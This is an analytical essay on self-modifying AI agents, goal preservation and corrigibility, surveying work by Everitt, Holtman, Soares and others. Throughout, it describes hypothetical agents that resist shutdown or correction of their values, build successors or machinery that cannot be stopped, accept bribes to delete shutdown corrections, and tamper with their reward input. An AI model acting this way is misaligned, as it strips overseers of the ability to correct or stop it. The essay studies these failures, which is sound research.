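A hedonistic agent judges each candidate successor by that successor's own utility function, and no utility function can give a higher rating than one that always returns 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to this constant function is optimal for a hedonistic agent, whatever its original goal was. The result holds even if the agent correctly predicts how badly it will play afterwards, because the new function gives bad play a 1 too. After the switch, the agent might not care whether anyone turns it off. At worst, it will care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop.

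The ignorant agent is typical of designs that treat the agent as standing outside the world, like a person playing a video game. It is indifferent to editing itself, so it might wreck its own circuits without expecting to do any worse. Its formula scores all possible successors equally, even though its utility function distinguishes between them.

### Why judge tomorrow by today's goal?

The realistic agent keeps its goal because it judges its future chess play by its present goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. By rationality they mean *means-rationality*, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, whether or not those ends are reasonable. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because by the time it fails to pursue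 the abandoned goal, it no longer has that goal.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of Southan and colleagues' paper adapts one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish the wall. On the paper's account, she isn't irrational if she doesn't press it. The critic replies that she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and knows she must keep the goal to get one.

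Another commenter suspected that the paper described hedonistic agents. Southan replied that it didn't, because the argument is only that dropping a goal doesn't leave the agent dissatisfied, not that it satisfies anything. The paper also doesn't predict that agents will drop their goals.

The critic seems right if Marian wants the wall to be blue, since her goal is then about the wall and not about what she will want tomorrow. Southan and colleagues' account fits her better if she wants only to avoid failing at any goal while she holds it. But an agent like that can't use its goal to choose a successor, because a successor that has lost the goal does as well by that standard as one that achieves it. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't settle this dispute, because it applies only to agents that already judge the future by their present utility function.

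### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem needs two conditions. First, neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about the next percept may depend on which edits it has made. Everitt and colleagues call this *modification-independence*. Second, the agent's first policy, π₁, must be optimal by the realistic formula. Then, at every step t and for every sequence of percepts,

Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

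Here h is the history the agent has actually reached, π_t is its policy at that point, and Q₁ is the realistic value under its original utility function. However often the agent has edited itself, its next action has the same value under that function as the action its first policy would have taken.

The proof goes one step at a time. If a successor would act worse than π₁ after some percept, installing it has lower expected utility, because the model gives every percept a positive probability. The successor can't make up the loss after other percepts, since π₁ is already optimal there. Installing π₁ would therefore be strictly better, so an agent that acts optimally won't install the worse successor. The successor it does install also acts optimally, so the same argument applies at the next step.

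The theorem still allows the agent to change itself. The agent can replace its code with a faster version that acts identically. It can also install bad responses to histories that it will never reach, because they begin with moves it won't make. It can even change its goal. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion imagines an agent that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and that then drops the condition about killing. Judged by the original goal, a successor without that condition is just as good as one with it, provided that killing people would never let the agent make more paperclips. In Everitt and colleagues' model, where any percept might arrive, this proviso would have to hold after every sequence of percepts the agent could receive.

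Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, object that the equation holds only with probability one, not for every sequence of percepts. The objection fails because both papers define beliefs so that every percept has a positive probability. If the agent gave some percept a probability of zero, it could install a terrible response to that percept without lowering its expected utility, as the agent with two buttons could for the message "this is the third time".

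An earlier result appears stronger because its agent never changes. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) considers an agent that chooses its next action and next policy together, and proves that it always keeps its present policy. His Proposition 4 assumes a constant discount factor, an environment that can neither read nor write the agent's program, and an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement. A strictly better policy would have to do better after some observation, but the agent's present policy already chooses the best available pair of action and next policy after every observation.

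Hibbard defends the last condition by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no improvement. That is sensible, but in the two-button case the same tie-breaking rule made the successor depend on the agent's starting program. Everitt and colleagues point out that the proposition shows only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, which is true even of ignorant agents. Their own theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties, so it can guarantee only that the agent's edits will be harmless. Neither result identifies a unique successor from the agent's values.

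Hibbard also explains why his result doesn't stop an agent from improving its beliefs. An agent can't use its present model of the world to show that a different model would predict better, because it would be judging the new predictions by the old ones. It has to compare both models' predictions with what it has already observed. But it can judge a new utility function by predicting the results of adopting it, and when it does, it prefers to keep the old one.

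### Keeping a goal that is wrong

If the designer made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist having it corrected. If an agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want, the agent will want to freeze its present values, like the narrowing agent, which stopped caring about others as it observed more. It may also remove any part of its program that makes it explore at random, since exploring usually lowers expected utility.

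*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify a goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates to it. The method applies to goals that don't include their own preservation as an end in itself. Under a condition on how the environment responds, the new goal has an optimal policy that acts as the old goal's policy would, apart from accepting updates. If this works in practice, a designer can build an agent that judges the future by its present goal and still lets people change that goal.

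The theorem also covers only changes to the utility function, not to the information that goes into it. The chess agent's utility is its latest reward. A realistic version won't set its utility function to 1, but it might still reprogram the chessboard to send a reward of 1 after every move, which would score very highly under its original utility function.

### How small errors grow

The theorem assumes an agent that always chooses the best action. Tětek and colleagues consider four kinds of small error that an agent might make instead. It may choose actions that are slightly worse than the best, or it may choose perfectly but with a utility function, beliefs or a discount factor that are slightly wrong. Only the first kind of error can grow through self-modification.

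Suppose the agent's first choice, including its choice of successor, is within ε of the best possible expected utility. Tětek and colleagues prove that at step t, the average loss from then on is at most

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 0.1 at the first step, about 0.29 at the eleventh and about 1 at the twenty-third. By the forty-fifth step it reaches 10, the most the agent could gain. The limit rises because the first agent discounts later losses. A loss of 1 at the twenty-third step counts as only 0.9²² ≈ 0.1 at the first step, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.1 may let it happen.

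They also show that an agent can come close to this limit. Suppose an agent has two moves, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Its first policy makes the good move and installs a second policy, which makes the good move and installs a third, and so on. Every policy from the forty-fifth onwards makes the bad move. Measured at the start, the whole chain loses 0.9⁴⁴ × 10 ≈ 0.097 in value, so installing it is within the agent's tolerance. By the forty-fifth step, the loss is all the value the agent could still have gained.

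The limit also applies only to the average loss. Suppose a particular first percept arrives 1% of the time, and the successor will respond to it by making the bad move forever. That loses 9 when it happens but only 0.09 on average, so an agent with the same tolerance might install that successor too.

Tětek and colleagues contrast this with an agent that can't modify itself and stays within ε of the best in every situation it meets. Much of the contrast comes from requiring this in every situation. A fixed policy that makes the good move for 44 steps and the bad move ever after would also be within 0.1 of the best at the start. Self-modification adds a way for a careful decision procedure to replace itself with a careless one. Knowing that it makes mistakes may not help the agent, because its reasoning about them can contain mistakes of the same size.

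Whether the growing loss is a failure depends on what the discount factor γ represents. If the agent cares less about later steps, it has lost at most 0.1 by its own standards. If the designer added discounting only to make the calculation manageable, the agent may lose nearly everything the designer wanted. A value specification that includes γ but not what γ represents doesn't determine how good a successor is.

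The other three kinds of error don't grow, because an agent that chooses perfectly passes on its slightly wrong goal or beliefs without making them worse. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 in total. The factor of 2 is needed because the agent may both overrate a bad policy and underrate a good one. If its probabilities for the next percept are off by at most 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65 out of a possible 10. Both limits are the same with or without self-modification.

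A loss that doesn't grow can still be enormous. Suppose the right discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. It can choose a utility of 1 for seven steps and 0 at every step afterwards, or 0 for seven steps and 1 at every step afterwards. At 0.9, the first option is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so the agent takes the first. At 0.99, the first is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will do so badly. Their agents also know exactly what each edit will do, but a real agent might have to test its edits on limited data. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that a better test result isn't a good enough reason for an edit if the agent can keep enlarging the range of candidates it chooses from, because with enough candidates, one will fit the test by luck. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic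 Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that, as a consequence, an edit that improves performance now can leave an agent unable to learn a general lesson from a limited number of human corrections.

### When others pay for different values

In *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification*, an agent's mother takes it out to lunch. She offers to pay if it edits itself to be so repulsed by eating animals that it becomes a vegetarian, and she can tell if it is lying. The agent would rather keep eating meat than have a free lunch, so it declines.

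A larger payment could change its mind. Suppose that, by its present utility function, a life without meat would be a loss equivalent to $5,000. It should turn down a $20 lunch but accept $6,000. An agent that accepts is still realistic, because it judges the future by its present utility function and correctly predicts what its successor will eat. But a year later, the successor orders lentils where the original would have ordered steak. Steak is better by the original utility function, so the equation in Everitt and colleagues' theorem no longer holds.

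This case violates the part of modification-independence that concerns beliefs, because what the agent expects to receive next now depends on its edit. In the proof, replacing a worse successor with the original policy could only help, because it changed only how the agent would act later. Here, it would also cost the agent $6,000. Everitt and colleagues call the assumption mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. The mother violates it just by reading those internals, which also violates Hibbard's condition that the environment can't read the agent's program.

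The part of the assumption about the utility function still holds, because this agent cares about food and money, not its own code. But some people care what their values are. The post's author, for example, would not want to want to kill people, even if God promised to prevent any attempt. For an agent like that, an edit can be bad in itself, so modification-independence fails even if nobody is watching.

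Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that a powerful AI would have many reasons to change its goals if it had to deal with others of similar power. It would do so only if it expected the change to make it better off by its old utility function. Usually, it will expect this only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function.

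Miller and colleagues argue that an agent's best course of action may include changing its utility function. It can seem that such a change could never help, because the agent could apparently keep its utility function and act as a different one recommends. But they imagine a villain with a brain scanner who will shoot you and destroy everything you value unless your utility function changes. No behaviour will satisfy the villain if the scan still shows the old values. Omohundro himself had allowed for something similar in 2008, when he noted that an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show it to an opponent to deter an attack.

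Some of Miller and colleagues' cases may not require the agent to change its values. In one, an agent promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Suppose her being nice is worth 10 to the agent and giving the reward lowers its utility by 3. Once she has been nice, the agent gains 3 by breaking its promise. Alice foresees this, so she is mean and the agent gets nothing. If the agent visibly edits itself to hate breaking promises, she is nice and it gets 7. But an updateless agent that Alice can predict also gets 7, because it keeps promises of this kind without changing its utility function. Miller and colleagues say the choice of decision theory probably matters in some of their cases, such as blackmail, but they leave it aside.

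The mother's offer is different because she pays the agent for its desires rather than its actions. An agent that ate only vegetables for the rest of its life but still liked the idea of steak wouldn't qualify. Changing its decision theory wouldn't earn it the money either. The proofs that updateless agents don't want to modify themselves exclude such payoffs by assuming that the problem is fair.

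When others reward particular values, the program an agent should become depends on what those others want as well as on its own values. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible expects to meet enemies who will try to harm it. It edits itself to hate green paperclips and lets everyone know. The enemies then make green paperclips to spite it, which serves its original goal. Miller and colleagues also think that many agents might all converge on nearly the same utility function, whatever they wanted at first, if the agents compete so fiercely that a small disadvantage is fatal and they can't agree to limit the competition.

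A series of edits can also lead an agent to values it would not have adopted in a single edit. Miller and colleagues imagine the paperclip agent forming an alliance with an agent that wants thumbtacks. To make the alliance binding, both change their utility functions to weight paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a third agent that likes thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Suppose war would leave 10 million paperclips and 10 million thumbtacks, while giving in would leave no paperclips and 40 million thumbtacks. With a weight of one half on each object, war scores 10 million and giving in scores 20 million, so they give in. The agent that originally wanted only paperclips now works to get rid of them, although it approved each edit by the values it had at the time.

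The paperclip agent could have prevented this at the first edit by adding a rule against any later edit that would be a loss under its original utility function. It would then have refused the third agent's demand. But the thumbtack agent joined the alliance because of the paperclip agent's new concern for thumbtacks, and it has less reason to trust that concern if the original utility function still controls whether the concern can be edited.

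## A successor that lacks part of the original values

The paperclip agent lost its original goal through bargains with others, but an agent can end up with a successor that lacks part of its values even if nobody offers it anything.

Suppose a greenhouse agent cares equally about tomatoes and cucumbers. Its utility is u1 + u2, where u1 scores the tomatoes and u2 scores the cucumbers. It has to choose between two planting plans.

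| Plan | u1 | u2 | Value to the original agent | Value to a successor with only u1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

The original agent picks B. A successor with only u1 picks A, which is 2 worse by the original's measure. If someone offers to put u2 back, the successor predicts that it would then pick B and score 6 on u1 instead of 10. It therefore refuses, and it would give up anything less than 4 to prevent the repair.

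The same reasoning applies to any set of options. A successor with only u1 picks whatever scores highest on u1, so adding another concern can't raise its u1 score and may lower it. If plan B had scored 10 and 6, the two plans would tie on u1 and the repair wouldn't lower the successor's score. The successor would then have no reason to refuse the repair or to ask for it.

A successor that lost knowledge, such as how to prune tomatoes, would want to learn it again, because it would grow fewer tomatoes and so do worse by its own measure. But a successor that has lost u2 does no worse by its own measure, just as an agent that has updated on heads sees nothing wrong with ignoring tails.

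The original agent could hide a mechanism in the successor's code that restores u2 later. But a successor that suspects this has a reason to look for the mechanism and remove it. Someone could also offer the successor more than 4 to accept the repair, but only if somebody who still cares about cucumbers is around to make the offer.

### Right choices without any values

If A and B are the only plans that will ever come up, a one-line program that always picks B is as good a successor as one that adds up two scores. It has no utility function, but it makes the choices the original agent wanted. Conversely, a program could contain a perfect copy of u2 in a file it never reads, and it would then choose without regard to cucumbers.

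As with the two buttons, the one-line program fails in situations its maker didn't provide for. If a third plan scores 9 on tomatoes and 4 on cucumbers, a successor that adds both scores switches to it, as the original agent would, but the one-line program still picks B.

Damage to the code has a similar effect. Arbital's *Utility indifference* considers an AI that wants to suspend itself once somebody has pressed an off button, and predicts that the AI would write a function for doing so if its code had none. A program that has such a function but no goal that requires it would have no reason to replace the function if a fault deleted it.

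One advantage of a program without values is that it has no u1 by which a repair could count as a loss. If its maker programmed it to accept an offer to add u2, it will accept.

An agent with a utility function may still copy it inaccurately. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory and can predict the future perfectly. In each time step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. After six steps, people press a button to end petrol production, and from then on each new petrol car is worth −2. Early in the run, Holtman lets the agent edit the value it will place on electric cars until the button is pressed. The agent is indifferent to raising this value from 1 to 1.5, because it would go on building petrol cars anyway. It refuses to raise the value to 2, because it might then build electric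 cars.

That indifference is harmless for an agent that foresees everything. But suppose a less well-informed agent makes the edit, and an unexpected upgrade then lets the factory build 15 electric cars in a step. These are worth 15 under the original values, less than the 20 from ten petrol cars, but 22.5 under the edited values. The successor therefore switches to electric cars and loses 5 a step by the original measure. An agent has a reason to copy a value accurately only if it expects an inaccuracy to matter.

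### A clause its holder has no reason to pass on

People who want to be able to switch an agent off have to give it a goal that includes shutting down on request. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) combines a normal utility function, U_N, with a shutdown utility function, U_S, which takes over if someone presses a button. If the agent expects less utility when the button is pressed than when it isn't, it will use resources to prevent the press. If it expects more, it will try to get the button pressed.

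They examine a technique called *utility indifference*, which removes both incentives by adding a correction f to the shutdown utility:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f if somebody does,

f = E(U_N | no press) − E(U_S | press).

E is the average the agent expects, given its first action. The correction makes the two cases equally good on average. Once somebody has pressed the button, f is a fixed number that no longer affects which action is best, so the agent maximizes U_S by shutting down.

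The problem arises when the agent builds other machines. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site and can make the machinery halt when someone presses the button. Suppose adding this feature takes a little extra work.

| Software | U_N if nobody presses | U_S if somebody presses | Correction f | Total if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
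| Halts on request | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Doesn't halt | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The machinery that doesn't halt scores terribly under the shutdown utility function, but the correction fully compensates the agent for that loss. The agent therefore builds it, however likely the shutdown button is to be pressed. Soares and colleagues prove that any saving, however small, is enough for this to happen, no matter how much shutdown utility is lost. The agent would also rewrite its own code to remove its shutdown behaviour if keeping it caused even a slight inconvenience.

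Without the correction, an agent that expected a press with probability 10% would value the halting software at 0.9 × 99 = 89.1 and the other software at 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. It would therefore build the halting software, but it would also have a reason to keep people away from the button.

The correction also makes the agent plan as if nobody will press the button, so it can raise the value it expects by arranging for a press whenever it is unlucky. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails, for an average of 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, heads becomes the only case without a press, and the agent values the toss at 10 instead of 5.

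Researchers sometimes call such designs reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. They mean that the agent has no wish to drop the clause but also no objection to creating an agent without it. For example, it might build a second agent with only the normal goal and then switch itself off. A penalty for switching itself off would prevent this, but the agent could still build the second agent and keep running.

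Other work finds the same weakness. *Human Control* (2023) shows that indifference can make an agent obey a shutdown instruction, but only if the agent can still obey no matter what it did earlier. The indifferent agent does nothing to ensure that it can. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simpler version in which an agent that reaches the button receives the reward it would have expected from that point on. Such an agent may still go around the button, or turn itself into an agent that doesn't have one.

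Holtman attributes part of the result in *Corrigibility* to its model, which puts the utility function outside the world. Nothing can damage the function there, so the agent never has a reason to protect it. Holtman's own model puts the function inside the world. He proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent with his version of the correction will protect its shutdown goal if there is any chance that the shutdown button will be pressed.

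The proof depends on Holtman calculating the correction from what an agent with an intact shutdown goal would have scored. Suppose that, from the button press onward, the normal goal would have scored 30, and an intact agent can score 10 by the shutdown goal. The correction is 30 − 10 = 20, which brings the intact agent's total to 30. If the agent has damaged its shutdown goal and scores only 4, the correction is still 20, so its total is 24, which is 6 lower than if it had left the goal intact.

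If the agent has instead built a second factory line that nobody can stop, even an intact agent could earn only 4, so the correction rises to 26 and the total is still 30. In Holtman's simulations, an agent with this correction protects its own goal but doesn't care whether the lines it builds can be stopped. It also won't give up a single car to save the equipment it will need for building electric cars after the button is pressed.

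Holtman fixes this with a penalty of 10,000 whenever an agent with the shutdown goal couldn't earn some minimum amount. The agent then builds lines it can stop and gives up the car. But it still has no reason to make sure it can stop a machine that builds only petrol engines, because the shutdown goal counts only finished cars. Holtman still expects advanced agents to prefer machines they can stop, since they may later want to use those machines for something else. That seems likely for an agent that is unsure what it will need, but it gives no protection if the agent is confident it will want engines forever.

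Even an agent that protects its shutdown goal may give up the correction if it is offered enough in return. In another simulation, a creature Holtman calls the Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars for deleting the correction. The agent turns down four cars but accepts six, and its successor then lobbies people to delay pressing the button. The designers may value the correction far more than the agent did.

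If Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent turns down 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. He warns that with a larger penalty, the agent might devote a lot of resources to protecting its code from giant meteorites, and it becomes easier to threaten. Suppose an attacker demands two petrol cars, worth 4, and has a 1 in 2,000 chance of changing the reward function if the agent refuses. Refusing carries an expected penalty of 5, so the agent hands over the cars.

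*Corrigibility Transformation* extends its method to the agents that an agent creates. The method lets the original agent refuse updates on behalf of all of them, and then rewards it as though it had refused, even when it accepts. By its own calculation, the original agent therefore loses nothing by creating agents that accept updates. The method also penalizes it for creating an agent that won't accept updates or won't pass the requirement on, and the penalty is larger than anything it could gain under its goal.

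The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. The paper doesn't offer a complete list, but suggests that for now the list could include training a neural network on a goal that resists updates. Soares and colleagues had already objected to penalties of this kind because they give the agent a reason to look for whatever the definition leaves out. The proof doesn't answer that objection because it applies only when the list is complete.

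The process that chooses successors may also change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that guarantees proved for one such process must be checked again when a revised version replaces it. It leaves open whether those guarantees would hold through a long series of revisions by language models.

### When the world turns out to be different

An agent can also lose a value without editing it, if its model of the world no longer includes the things the value refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature. It learned classical physics, so its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects. Its utility function still depends on how atoms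 move, but the new model may contain nothing that corresponds to that movement. An agent's *ontology* is its model of what exists, and de Blanc calls this situation an *ontological crisis*.

Suppose the same thing happens to u2 in the greenhouse, and the successor's code treats a missing input as zero. Every plan then scores 0 on u2, so the successor picks A. If someone later works out what u2 should mean in the new model, the successor will refuse the correction because it would lower its score by 4. The agent therefore needs a way to translate its values before a successor without u2 starts making decisions.

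One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal entirely by the agent's own inputs, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. AIXI, the reward-maximising agent, works this way. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because people who build an agent usually care about its effects on the world, and because the agent might manipulate its reward signal, as the chess agent could.

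His alternative is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one. The translation φ gives a probability φ(o | s) that the new state s corresponds to the old state o. The new utility of s is then an average of old utilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U_old(o), summed over every old state o.

De Blanc finds φ together with a second translation in the opposite direction, adjusting both so that each model can imitate the other. The program translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. The result should match the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same observations for the agent. The program searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total mismatch.

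De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a four-cell corridor and wants to stand in the cell at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the left and right ends to the old left and right ends, the second cell to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. It split the middle cell about evenly between the old second and third. The right end therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

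The answer is less obvious if the agent's goal was to stand in the third of the four cells, which was two steps from the left end and one step from the right. In the longer corridor, the third cell is two steps from the left end, but the fourth is the one that is one step from the right. De Blanc's translation would give the fourth cell a utility of 1 and the third about 0.5. The agent's old values don't determine whether a successor that stands in the fourth cell has kept the goal or lost it, because both descriptions fit the same cell in the original corridor and the agent never had to decide which one it cared about.

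De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. He suggests that a programmer could define the utility function in a model people understand and have it translated into all the other models before switching the agent on. That would avoid leaving the translation to a successor that has already lost the value, but the programmer would have to include the right models in advance.

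### Values not yet worked out

An agent may also be unable to pass on a value because it doesn't yet know what the value is. Wei Dai raised this problem about people, whose preferences are often unclear and can change in response to arguments. He asked whether someone who wants to be more like a rational agent should stop listening to arguments and fill in the unclear parts of their preferences with indifference or at random. He thought this made little sense, but he wasn't sure what people should do instead.

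Vladimir Nesov replied that if an argument changes what someone prefers, the change is bad by their earlier preference, but refusing to consider arguments may be worse, since they would never get a clearer idea of what they want. He thought the aim should be to work out a preference that stays fixed, and that a fixed preference can be fully specified without being fully known. He compared it to a computer program, whose code completely determines whether it will ever stop, though someone could run it for years and still not know. An argument can help a person find out what their preference implies without changing it, as a proof helps a mathematician.

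Filling the unclear parts with indifference can lead the successor to choose worse plans. Suppose the greenhouse agent knows u1 but hasn't worked out u2, and thinks there is an even chance that u2 gives plan B a 6 or a 0. Plan B is then worth 6 + 3 = 9 on average and plan A is worth 10, so the agent would pick A if it had to choose now. If it could work out u2 first, it would pick B half the time and get 12, and pick A otherwise and get 10. That averages 11, so finding out is worth up to 1. A successor that is indifferent about cucumbers would pick A and have no reason to find out. The agent should instead pass on the unanswered question, along with whatever it has for answering it.

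Being undecided differs from being indifferent, even if nobody ever works out the answer. *The shutdown problem* distinguishes indifference from what it calls a *preferential gap*. Someone indifferent between two jobs will prefer either one if its pay goes up by a dollar. Someone with a preferential gap may still have no preference after the raise, because the jobs are good in ways that are hard to compare. If the original agent has such a gap and its successor is indifferent, the successor will choose based on tiny advantages in cases where the original would still have had no preference.

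A successor that keeps its predecessor's uncertainty about values may still avoid resolving it. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) imagines an agent that is evenly split on whether it should value cake or death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which value is right. If it judges its later choices by its present, evenly split values, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking would lead it to bake the cake half the time and cause the deaths half the time, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes the three deaths, worth 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

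The agent does better if it judges each outcome by the values that turn out to be correct. Asking is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, so it asks. But if it can foresee that the programmers will say "cake", asking is worth only 1. Not asking leaves it evenly split and is worth 1.5, so it again avoids the question.

Armstrong concludes that the agent's actions must not shift the values it expects to end up with, whatever other facts it takes as given. An agent that can foresee the answer "cake" must therefore value cake already. This fits Nesov's view, since the agent can then learn its values by asking but can't choose them that way.

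The picture may not fit people as well. Another participant in the discussion with Dai and Nesov objected that human preferences aren't separate from the rest of the mind, and that hunger or tiredness can affect what someone concludes about morality. If a person would reach different final views depending on whether they heard an argument before or after lunch, it is hard to say which view they were working out. An agent built to finish that person's reasoning would need a rule for choosing between the views, and the person may have no preference about which rule it uses.

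### When losing a value may be fine

People often let their values change and rarely think of it as a disaster. Someone who doesn't especially like children now may decide to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake. An agent with limited memory might also benefit from deleting a part of its utility function that it almost never uses.

The greenhouse agent can check whether deleting u2 is worthwhile. Suppose storing u2 lowers the agent's score by 0.1 on the original measure, and there is a 1% chance that its successor will ever have to choose between plans A and B. Without u2, the successor would pick A, which scores 2 less than B on the original measure. The expected loss from deleting u2 is 0.02, which is less than 0.1, so the original agent should delete it. The same is true whenever the chance is below 5%.

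But the agent may have estimated the chance wrongly. If the chance is really 10%, the expected loss is 0.2 and the original would want u2 back. The successor might discover the mistake but would have no reason to correct it. An agent that deletes a value should therefore be more certain of its estimate than one that deletes a file it could download again. It should also consider the deletions its successors may make, since small losses can add up over a chain of successors, as they did for agents that choose slightly imperfectly.

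Losing some of one's values can seem good in itself. A woman who has lost an old grudge doesn't want it back, and most people would say she is better off. But a man who has lost all concern for his friends might not want that back either. Both judge their loss by the values they have left, so their contentment is no evidence that the loss was good.

It makes more sense to ask what they wanted beforehand. The woman may have wished for years that she could let the grudge go, in which case losing it gave her something she valued. The future parent who wants to become someone who loves a child also gets something they already valued. An agent with preferences like these can include them in its utility function and choose its successor accordingly. The greenhouse agent never wanted to stop caring about cucumbers, so it has no such reason to accept a successor without u2.

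This test leaves out some changes that people would call improvements. A committed racist may not want to lose his prejudice, but others have good reason to hope that he does. He might reject it himself if he thought carefully enough about what he cares about, in which case, on Nesov's view, losing it would bring him closer to the preference he had all along. If no amount of thought would lead him to reject it, losing it is good for other people but a loss by his own standards. Designers who give an agent a shutdown clause are in a similar position to those other people. They want to be able to stop the agent because its values may be wrong, but the agent may have no reason of its own to agree.

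## Trusting a successor whose choices cannot be predicted

The greenhouse agent had only two plans to compare, so it could see that a successor without u2 would pick the wrong one. Once such a successor is running, it won't try to get u2 back, so its maker has to check it beforehand. But one reason to build a successor is that it may find plans its maker can't, and then the maker has no list of plans to check.

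Someone who writes a chess program stronger than herself also cannot predict every move it will make. If she could, she could play those moves and would be just as strong. She can still be confident that it will beat her, because she knows it looks for moves that lead to checkmate and looks further ahead than she can.

Demski and colleagues take a requirement called the *Vingean Principle* from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Any proof that a maker can trust its successor must allow that the maker may be unable to predict what the successor will do, so the maker has to rely on general facts about how the successor chooses. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that a human author can't realistically portray a character far more intelligent than any human. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents doesn't meet the requirement, because those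 agents know exactly which policy each edit will install.

### Rewriting only on proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an early design for a self-rewriting agent that relies on mathematical proof. The program has two parts. One interacts with the environment, while the other searches for proofs about the whole program, including the search itself. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, environment and utility function. It searches for new code and a proof that running this code now has higher expected utility than carrying on unchanged. When it finds both, it runs the code, which may rewrite any part of the machine.

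A machine that stays unchanged keeps searching, so the proof has to account for better rewrites the machine might find later. Suppose a machine will run for 1,000 days and earns 1 a day. On day 100 it considers rewrite A, which would earn 2 a day but delete the proof search. With 900 days left, A is worth 1,800. If the search would find rewrite B, worth 3 a day, on day 600, then waiting for B is worth 500 × 1 + 400 × 3 = 1,700, and the machine should install A. If the search would find B on day 500, waiting is worth 400 × 1 + 500 × 3 = 1,900. In that case, a machine with consistent axioms can't prove that A is better, so it keeps searching.

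Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, but only relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial search. The search gives each method of proof an initial probability and spends time on it in proportion to that probability. If the designer had given more weight to the method that leads to B, the machine might have found B on day 100 and earned 2,700 from then on. Two machines with the same utility function can install different successors because they looked for proofs in a different order.

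If several rewrites are equally good, the machine installs the first one it finds a proof for, since waiting for another would waste time. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that accepts any rewrite it can prove is no worse than carrying on. That version might install a program that differs from the present one only in its variable names.

A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove is one, and Schmidhuber notes that in some environments it could never prove that any change is an improvement. He thinks this shouldn't worry us, because people can't do much either when there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. That argument seems hasty, since engineers routinely adopt changes based on tests and experience, without anything like a proof.

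### The Löbian obstacle

Relying on proof causes a further difficulty when the successor will also act on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) models agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar ones in turn. A property *tiles* if it persists along this chain because no earlier agent wants to remove it, like a tile pattern repeating across a floor. The simplest version of the model runs into a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*.

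Suppose a parent takes an action only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action will keep the plants alive. It considers building a child that follows the same rule and also uses T. Building the child is itself an action, so the parent must first prove that it will keep the plants alive. The parent can't predict what the child will do, but it knows that the child will act only on a proof, and it would like to argue from that fact.

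1. The child will take an action only if T proves that the action keeps the plants alive.
2. If T proves that an action keeps the plants alive, then the action does keep them alive.
3. So whatever the child does will keep the plants alive.

The parent can prove step 1 by reading the child's code. Step 2 causes a problem, even though the parent relies on T for all its own decisions. By Löb's theorem, which also explains the mistake with the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only when it can prove S. If the parent could prove step 2 for every action, it could prove that every action keeps the plants alive, including flooding the greenhouse, and its rule would allow it to do anything.

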